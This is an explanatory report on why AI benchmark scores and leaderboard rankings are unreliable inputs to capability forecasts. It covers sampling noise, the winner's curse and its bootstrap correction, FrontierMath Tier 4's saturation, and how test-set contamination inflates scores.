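# How unreliable benchmark rankings affect extrapolations of AI capability trends

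## How test answers become scores, rankings and forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be mathematics problems, programming jobs or exam questions. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by users' votes. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model. Forecasters draw a line through the best scores from several years and extend it to estimate what AI will be able to do later.

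Benchmarks have influenced AI research as well as measured it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods on a US defence agency's 1987 speech-recognition benchmark, which contributed to a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and funding recovered.

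Benchmark scores contain errors because models answer some questions correctly by chance, developers train towards the tests, and people choose which results to publish. Any of these can change the order of a leaderboard without distorting the trend that forecasters extrapolate. The trend can also be wrong even when the rankings are stable.

### From one answer to a forecast

A tester runs Heron, a hypothetical model released in July 2026, on a hypothetical benchmark of 200 mathematics problems. Heron works on each problem inside a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and settings a tester uses to run a model on a benchmark.

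The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the harness in full. The model may reason at length and run Python code, but each piece of code must finish within 30 seconds. The model must submit its answer as a Python function, and the attempt ends at one million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). In November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because models kept running out, then re-ran some recent strong models. OpenAI has published different FrontierMath scores from its own set-up. Epoch says the scores may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more computation or a different subset of problems.

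A grader then marks the answers. Epoch's rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong or missing one, and no credit for the method. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a case in which the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint, and the answer still received the point.

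Suppose Heron gets 124 of its 200 problems right, for an average score of 62%. It ranks first on the leaderboard, three problems ahead of Kestrel, a rival from the same month that got 121 right (60.5%). Plover ranks lower, with 110 right (55%).

The forecaster usually keeps only the frontier from this table, which is the sequence of models that each had the best score when released. Suppose the earlier frontier models scored 31% in January 2025, 43% in July 2025 and 51% in January 2026. The forecaster adds Heron's 62% to this series and leaves Kestrel out.

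The forecaster then fits a line or curve to scores against date (or against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model) and extends it forward. The least-squares line, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the line and the scores, rises by 20.2 points a year through these four scores. It reaches 82% in July 2027 and an impossible 102% in July 2028, so forecasters often prefer an S-shaped curve for percentage scores. The common choice is the logistic curve, which assumes that ln(p/(1−p)) rises in a straight line over time, where p is the share of problems solved. On the same four scores, it gives 79% for July 2027 and 90% for July 2028. The line and the curve fit the past scores about equally well, but their forecasts two years out differ by about 12 points.

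### What a reported score is made of

Capability means what a model can do across the whole range of tasks that a benchmark stands for. Nobody observes it directly. What the leaderboard shows is a sum:

reported score = capability + benchmark-specific gain + sampling noise + effect of selection

All four terms are measured in points on the benchmark's scale. Capability is the score Heron would get if it were tested on every mathematics problem of this kind and difficulty, written or unwritten, say 55. Benchmark-specific gain is the part of a score increase that does not carry over to other tests of the same capability, say 4 points. Sampling noise is the chance variation from a single run on a finite set of problems. It lowers a score as often as it raises one, and here it adds 2 points. The effect of selection is the increase from choosing this result out of several because it was high,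 say 1 point. The public sees only the total, 62, and cannot tell from it how much each term contributed.

Luck could easily account for two points. If the 200 problems were independent draws, the standard error of Heron's score (the typical size of a chance miss) would be √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 points. Results can also vary by chance between runs on the same problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

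Selection, the habit of reporting the best of several results, is easy to confuse with noise because it depends on noise. Noise averages out over many repeats, whereas selection raises every score.

The sum has no separate term for the harness, so it describes a model in one particular harness. A better harness can raise the capability term, since a model can do more when it can run code.

### Rank, level and slope

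Discussions of AI progress tend to conflate three questions: which model is best (rank), how good it is (level), and how fast the best level is rising (slope). The invented numbers show how much the answers can diverge.

If Heron had been slightly less lucky and solved 120 problems, it would have scored 60%. Kestrel would then lead with 60.5% and be reported as the best model. The forecast would change little, because the frontier score for July 2026 would fall by only 1.5 points and the fitted slope would drop from 20.2 to 19.3 points a year.

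Now suppose that 4 points of every model's score, old and new, come from benchmark-specific gain. The order of the models and the slope of the trend are still right, but every score is 4 points too high, which is a level error.

A recent gain can distort the forecast without changing the ranking. If it adds 4 points each to Heron's and Kestrel's scores and nothing to the earlier models' scores, the leaderboard still has Heron and Kestrel in the right order, and re-running the test would confirm that order. But the latest frontier score overstates capability by 4 points. Removing those points lowers the slope to 17.8 points a year and the forecast for July 2027 from 82% to 77%. An error that changes the measured rate of improvement is a slope error, and it grows with every year that the forecaster extends the line.

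A buyer choosing between models mostly needs their rank. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack needs its capability level and can ignore its rank. Forecasters need both the capability level and how fast it changes over time.

### Forecasting a score and forecasting a capability

"The best score on this benchmark will be 82% in July 2027" is a score forecast. Anyone can check it on that date, and it will be correct if the four terms together keep rising as they did before, regardless of which ones rise. An example of a capability forecast is that models will by then handle four-fifths of the problems of this kind that mathematicians meet in their work. Making this forecast requires knowing how much each term contributes, and having some reason to think the benchmark resembles the work.

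People are decent at the first kind, at least when forecasting a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened and rose to 24% soon afterwards, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. Forecasters did worse on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they predicted 62% and the outcome was 82%.

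The same people predicted consequences less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. These results are suggestive evidence at best, because there were only a handful of questions, revenue depends on prices and sales as well as on what models can do, and the starting figure in the survey was out of date.

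Score forecasts can also be far off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to reach 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Based on recent results, the institute now thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Epoch's review also describes a disagreement that more reliable scores would not resolve. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects machines to match humans in all areas fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that this will take several decades. They differ crucially in how much they trust benchmarks as a proxy for progress towards that point, so they could agree on next year's scores and still make forecasts that are decades apart. Bengio, Clare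 and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that the relationship between benchmark and real-world performance is poorly understood. For example, a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software.

### The life of FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, shows most clearly how quickly a benchmark can run out of unsolved problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of it, each typically spending some weeks on a piece of research and reducing the result to one problem with a checkable answer. The original set had 50 problems, 48 of them private. Epoch wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

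When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Five days later, Wolf (2025) reported a score of 6.3%, or three problems out of 48, for OpenAI's o4-mini in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set | Source |
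|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | original | Wolf |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected | QbitAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected | QbitAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected | QbitAI |

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores sit so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly register further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, rounds the score to 98%. (OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems with their solutions.)

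The scores in the table should not be fitted to a trend without accounting for a change in the test partway down. After OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, Epoch AI audited the whole benchmark, using AI models to flag doubtful problems and mathematicians to check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, as of 12 June 2026, 12 Tier 4 problems had been corrected and 7 removed, leaving 43 of the original 50, 31 of them unchanged. Under the old version, a model could lose the point for correctly answering a faulty problem, so the repairs may account for some unknown part of the rise from 38% to 83%.

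Even with that allowance, scores rose faster than traders expected. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a best score of 90% or more by the end of the year, and thought 60 to 70% was the most likely range. The market's terms accept a corrected problem set of comparable difficulty, and Astra passed 90% with more than three months left in the year.

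There are still many mathematical problems that AI systems have not yet solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, and asked AI systems for proofs or disproofs that a computer can verify. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two (3%). Its successors can exceed its Tier 4 score by at most 2.4 points, however much better they become at mathematics.

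### Who relies on trend fits

Independent forecasters use capability indexes most openly. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, based part of her predictions for 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number estimated from its scores on many benchmarks (37 at the time). The top model stood at 154 and the index had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for the end of 2026. She then used that forecast to predict scores on individual benchmarks. An index of 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers, which she lowered to perhaps 80% because progress tends to slow near the maximum score. For Tier 4, she used the score the index implied without adjusting it.

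Other forecasters extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures uses this extrapolation as one of three methods to forecast when an automated coder will arrive, and each author chooses how much weight to give each method.

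The laboratories' reliance is less explicit and shows mainly in the industry's spending. Bengio and colleagues describe AI developers as betting that computing power will remain important, with hundreds of billions of dollars announced for data centres. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat such spending by the big technology firms as an implicit forecast. They also note that a firm may spend because it fears falling behind a competitor, whatever it believes about the trend.

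Governments get trend fits through their advisers. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report*. In it, Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI completes software tasks about 30 minutes long 80% of the time, and that this length doubles every seven months. If the trend holds, they project tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Sarma and colleagues recommend that US agencies and Congress make plans with explicit triggers for reassessment. One example is an AI system completing a multiweek software project on its own, at which point planners would have to revise any assumption that advanced AI is still a long way off.

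## How much of a ranking is sampling luck

A leaderboard's order would change with the tasks chosen, even if no developer trained towards the test. A benchmark includes only a sample of the possible tasks, and a different sample would suit some models better and others worse.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model can solve a share p of all the tasks that a benchmark stands for. Its result on one task picked at random is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1−p). Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

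standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of the time, such a score falls within 3.6 points (1.96 standard errors) of the true value. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this luck into two parts. One is which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, and the other is variation in the model's answers, since it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The two variances add up, and the formula above already covers both for a single run. Repeated runs average out the luck in the answers but not the luck in the tasks. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from zero to one across tasks, repeated runs can remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

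Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much chance variation in a model's answers affects its score on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real issues from software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a model has to resolve each one so that automated tests pass. The researchers ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero did not eliminate the differences between runs.

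One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts but not others. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, while the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, so luck in the answers made up about half the variance. For Devstral-2, a stronger model that averaged 63.5%, the same calculation gives about a quarter. These shares are rough because ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

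Small improvements take many runs to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Scores generally vary more between runs when there are fewer tasks. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs reached 4.0 points for one agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark.

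### Why the top score is usually too high

Chance is as likely to lower a model's score as to raise it, but the top-ranked model's score is more likely to have been raised than lowered.

If two models are equally good, the higher of their two scores is too high by 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard errors on average. This assumes that the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard error. The higher-scoring model is the one with the higher error, which equals the mean of the two errors plus half the gap between them. The mean has an expected value of zero and the gap has an expected value of 2/√π standard errors, so the expected value of the higher error is 1/√π standard errors.

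The expected maximum for n models is n∫xΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x)dx, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a more general form of this integral that covers every position in the ranking. The next table converts the results into points for a 500-task benchmark on which every model's true score is 79%.

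| Equally good models | Expected excess of the top score, in standard errors | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.6 |

This excess is called the winner's curse. The top observed score tends to overstate the top model's true score because luck helped that model reach the top. The name comes from auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder was often the one who had most overestimated the field's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decisions where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. The overstatement shrinks as the true gaps between the options widen, and this pattern held when Smith and Winkler corrected their simulation in 2007.

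The table overstates the problem for real leaderboards because it assumes independent errors. Models on a leaderboard usually face the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. A benchmark that happens to contain many easy tasks therefore raises every score without favoring any model. If the errors of each pair of models have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would cut the 4.6 points for 100 models to 3.2.

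Suppose Heron and Kestrel, the hypothetical models that solved 124 and 121 of 200 problems, both solved the same 103 problems and both failed the same 58. Of the other 39, Heron alone solved 21 and Kestrel alone solved 18, and only these 39 affect the ranking. If each of them was equally likely to go to either model, chance would typically move the gap by √39, or about 6 problems. Heron's lead of 3 is well within that range. Treating the two scores as independent would give a typical movement of almost 10 problems.

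Testing models on the same tasks can also make a lead more secure than it looks. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds benchmarks from records of agents at work, compared nine models on 107 such benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 29.3%, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap widely (28.7 to 38.2 and 24.8 to 34.0). Yet Opus came first in 99.9% of random re-draws of the benchmarks, because the two models' scores rose and fell together. The interval for the difference between them was 1.7 to 6.6 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.86 between their errors. The order of the next four models remained unresolved.

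### Estimating the luck at each position

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess for real leaderboards ("SOTA" stands for state of the art). They extend the winner's curse to every position and call the result rank-induced bias. At position k it is

b(k) = E[observed score of the model at position k − true score of that same model]

where E stands for the average over many imagined leaderboards, each with a fresh draw of N tasks. The value b(1) is the winner's curse. Among equally good models the bias is positive near the top and negative near the bottom, where bad luck has put some of them.

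Nobody can draw fresh tasks from the imagined supply, so Xu and colleagues re-draw from the tasks that the benchmark already has. Statisticians call this a bootstrap. Their version, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the N tasks, where m is smaller than N. The same task may come up more than once. Keep all models' results on each task together, which preserves the correlation between models.
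2. Score and rank all the models on the drawn tasks.
3. For each position, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each position.
5. Multiply each average by √(m/N), because a score on m tasks is noisier than a score on N tasks. Subtract the result from the published score at that position.

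By default, m is N^0.9, rounded down. With 500 tasks, each draw has 268 tasks and the factor in the last step is 0.73.

An ordinary bootstrap draws N problems each time, which fails when models are tied or nearly tied. Suppose Heron and Kestrel are equally good, so that each would win half of all fresh leaderboards. Heron's observed lead of 3 problems is then an accident, but the bootstrap resamples the observed results as if they were the truth. With 200 problems per draw, Heron comes out ahead about 68% of the time. Drawing only 20 problems lowers that to about 56%, because smaller draws are noisier and the accidental lead stays the same. Writing more problems for the benchmark would not help, because the typical accidental lead and the noise in the draws would shrink at the same rate.

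*Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) proves the general result that when some of the true values are tied, the ordinary bootstrap's estimate of how a rank varies does not converge to the right answer, however large the sample. The m-out-of-N version does converge if m grows while m/N shrinks towards zero. Xu and colleagues prove a matching result for their score adjustment, assuming that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups.

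The default draws 268 of 500 tasks, which is not a small fraction, so it is only a partial fix. But smaller draws can hide real differences between models. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart, the better one came first in 96.9% of the default draws but in only 80.8% of much smaller ones. Of the six draw sizes Xu and colleagues tried, the default gave the lowest estimate of inflation at the top on all 14 leaderboards they examined.

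Xu and colleagues use the same draws to measure how secure each rank is. They count how often each model lands at each position, then cut off the lowest and highest 10% of its results and report the remaining range as an 80% rank interval. To form tiers, they go down the leaderboard from the top and add models to the current tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one position. They start a new tier when a model's interval no longer fits. They publish the adjusted scores, rank probabilities, intervals and tiers as RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report).

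### SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 2026 had 173 entries, each combining a model with a harness. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, both running Claude 4.5 Opus but in different harnesses. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to each score, which gives an estimated score of 78.3% without it. Because the entries tied, the 0.9 points is the average of the adjustments for first and second place. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points. Both adjustments are far below the 4.6 points in the table above, because the entries differ in ability and their errors are correlated.

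The order at the top is much less certain than it looks from the scores. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry, which scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. Both leaders have rank intervals from 1 to 6. Two entries that tied for ninth place could plausibly rank anywhere from 5th to 21st. The top tier contains 13 entries with 80% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals.

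During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers who claim a new record should lead by more than the winner's curse. This is a sensible warning, but those seven records may still be real, because earlier record holders had benefited from luck too, and the 0.9 points describe the leaderboard of early 2026 rather than each contest in 2025. Testing a particular record would require comparing the old and new leaders task by task. A lead of four tasks would seldom pass, because even if two entries had different results on only 20 tasks, chance would typically move the gap by √20, or about 4.5 tasks.

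This matters less to a forecaster who fits a line through all the records, because overstating every record by the same amount would shift the line without changing its slope.

### Fourteen leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 leaderboards from five benchmark families, using snapshots from August 2024 to April 2026. Besides software engineering, the benchmarks cover customer service (Tau2-Bench), following instructions, and answer quality as rated by an AI judge. The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven leaderboards. On 12 of the 14, the top tier had more than one entry. The table lists ten of them, from most tasks to fewest.

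| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30 | 43.43 | 4 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.56 | 77.44 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
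| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest adjustments, but the size of the lead also matters. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom have 114 tasks each, but the Telecom leader was so far ahead that luck had little to do with its first place. WildBench's top score barely changes, yet two models share its top tier, so a small adjustment does not always mean the order is settled.

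### Testing the correction

Nobody knows the true scores of real models, so Xu and colleagues tested the method in two indirect ways. First, they randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, 200 times. They ranked the models on one half, then checked the selected models' scores on the other half, which wasn't used to select them. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. The errors would be smaller on a full benchmark, which has twice as many tasks.

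The correction worked much better on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22 points, which is still a large overstatement. On Tau2 Airline, the correction turned an overstatement of 4.35 points into an understatement of 1.59.

The second test used simulated benchmarks, for which the true scores are known. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each entry an ability and each task a difficulty to the SWE-bench Verified results, then used it to generate 100 artificial leaderboards. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it. With an ordinary bootstrap instead, it was still 0.46 points too high.

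The correction improves the accuracy of any one score much less. In the simulation, the winner's typical error (the root mean squared error, which counts misses in both directions) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction subtracts the average effect of selection, so each score still includes its own good or bad luck.

The method can also overcorrect when one model is clearly ahead. In the simulation with two models 10 points apart, the true overstatement was below 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points on average.

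### What the correction assumes

The method treats tasks as independent draws from one population, but real benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, where allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project shift together, the first-place adjustment rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. They regard this as a stress test because there are so few projects. It suggests that the estimate of inflation is less sensitive to the independence assumption than the list of models that share the lead.

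*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, varied more between subjects than between different wordings of the prompt. A different mix of subjects could therefore change which model ranks first, even if the benchmark had enough questions to make sampling noise negligible.

More tasks reduce the winner's curse, but slowly. If the leading models are equally good, the expected inflation is about δ/√N, where δ depends on how many models compete and how strongly their results are correlated. Keeping the inflation below a target ε then requires

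N ≥ (δ/ε)²

For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate δ at 25.1 from the first-place adjustment (1.12 × √500). Keeping the inflation below 1 point would take about 631 tasks, below half a point about 2,522, and below a tenth of a point about 63,000. These numbers apply to a fixed set of models. Adding models of similar strength would increase δ, although the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of models.

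Keeping the tasks secret does not reduce this noise. Private benchmarks may even be noisier, because hard, unpublished problems are expensive to write, which limits their number. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the 43 problems of the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, with a standard error of 5.7 points. Claude Fable 5's 7-point lead over Sol amounts to about three problems.

Secrecy does help against training towards the test, which the correction cannot detect. Xu and colleagues also note that contamination and selective reporting can add biases that their method does not remove. If Heron's developer had trained it on problems like those in the benchmark, Heron would do well in every re-draw, and the method would count the 4 points gained from that training as ability.

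## How training towards a benchmark raises scores and reorders models

Of the hypothetical model Heron's 62 points, 4 were benchmark-specific gain, which would not appear on other tests. Developers can produce such gains on purpose or by accident. The most direct way is contamination, in which the benchmark's tasks or close equivalents end up in the training data. Developers may also train a model on other tasks of the same kind, or try several training methods and keep the one that scores best on the benchmark.

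Training towards a benchmark may raise a model's score through memorization of particular tasks, a narrow skill at one kind of task, or a general improvement. Researchers can distinguish between these by training two versions of the model, one with the benchmark training and one without, and comparing their scores on different sets of tasks.

| Source of the gain | Original tasks | New tasks of the same kind | Another benchmark of the same capability |
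|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | higher | unchanged | unchanged |
| Narrow skill | higher | higher | unchanged |
| General skill | higher | higher | higher |

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, so they usually write new tasks of equal difficulty and check whether the model scores lower on them than on the old ones. A drop suggests that the model memorized the old tasks. This method doesn't detect a narrow skill at that type of task, because the skill raises scores on the new tasks too.

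### Exact copies of the test

The effect of including a copy of the test in a model's training data depends heavily on the stage of training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers train it on far fewer examples, such as questions with worked answers (fine-tuning), or reward it for correct answers (reinforcement learning).

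In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers added copies of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, to the pretraining data of small models. With ten or fewer copies, scores stayed close to those of models trained without any, but with about 100 copies they reached the ceiling. Adding fresh text weakened the effect because the copies then made up a smaller share of the training data.

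A gain that is invisible after pretraining can still appear later. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that training on five copies of a test gave models no consistent advantage at first, and further pretraining on clean text seemed to erase any advantage there was. Fine-tuning on related tasks then made the advantage reappear, and for most of the models it did this more strongly than reinforcement learning. A developer who checks a model only after pretraining could wrongly conclude that the copies did no harm.

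A few copies of a benchmark in the fine-tuning data are enough to raise a model's score substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three fine-tuned versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks, while the one trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks averaged 53.3%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, but the contaminated version still beat it on two of the six benchmarks, including Minerva Math (44.5% to 37.5%). Because the contaminated training set included all the test tasks, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from memorization and how much from improved skill.

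### Reworded and equivalent tasks

Developers commonly look for contamination by searching the training data for long strings of text that also occur in the test. This search misses reworded tasks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study soft contamination, which is training on what they call semantic duplicates. These are training examples that differ from a test task in wording but are so similar in content that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the task.

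The team searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. The search worked as follows:

1. Take a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text.
2. Convert every text and every benchmark task into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
3. For each programming task, select 100 matches from the closest 0.1% of each dataset.
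4. Have one AI model judge whether each match is a semantic duplicate, and a stronger model check the matches that the first one accepted.

Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues tried decontamination methods that developers have published and some standard alternatives, but the best single method removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

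Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because they searched only a sample and the judge missed some duplicates. But false matches raise the figures, since one out of 100 is enough to mark a problem as duplicated. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated matches, independently of each other, 63% of problems would be marked by mistake. The second check should remove many of these errors. They hardly affect the MBPP figure, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

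Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), found that models scored much higher on the programming tasks that most resembled the training data than on those that least resembled it. Task difficulty could also explain this gap, because easy tasks are more common on the internet and models solve them more often even without having seen them. Spiesberger and colleagues found more duplicates for easier CodeForces problems.

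### The controlled training experiment

To measure the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen tasks), then tested it on both halves and on a control, a different benchmark from roughly the same field. MuSR, one of the three split benchmarks, requires a model to combine scattered pieces of information. The table shows the change in the model's score after this training, in percentage points, with a range where there were several kinds of equivalent task.

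| Benchmark (score before) | Training material | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0%) | exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | equivalent tasks | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0.0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9%) | exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | equivalent tasks | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP (46.4%) | exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
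| MBPP | equivalent tasks | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The MuSR results suggest that the model learned a narrow skill. It improved as much on tasks it had not seen as on those it had, but it did not improve on the control, a set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The control is weak evidence, though, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on it when guessing would give about 24%, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

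Training on exact copies of half the MBPP tasks raised scores a lot on those tasks and hardly at all on the others, so the gain was mostly memorization. Training on equivalent tasks raised scores on both halves and on the control, HumanEval, another set of Python problems, which is closer to a general gain in basic programming. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles had been in Olmo 3's original training data.

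Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates. This barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score from 36.9% to 22.9%. Material on the same topic was therefore not enough to produce the gains.

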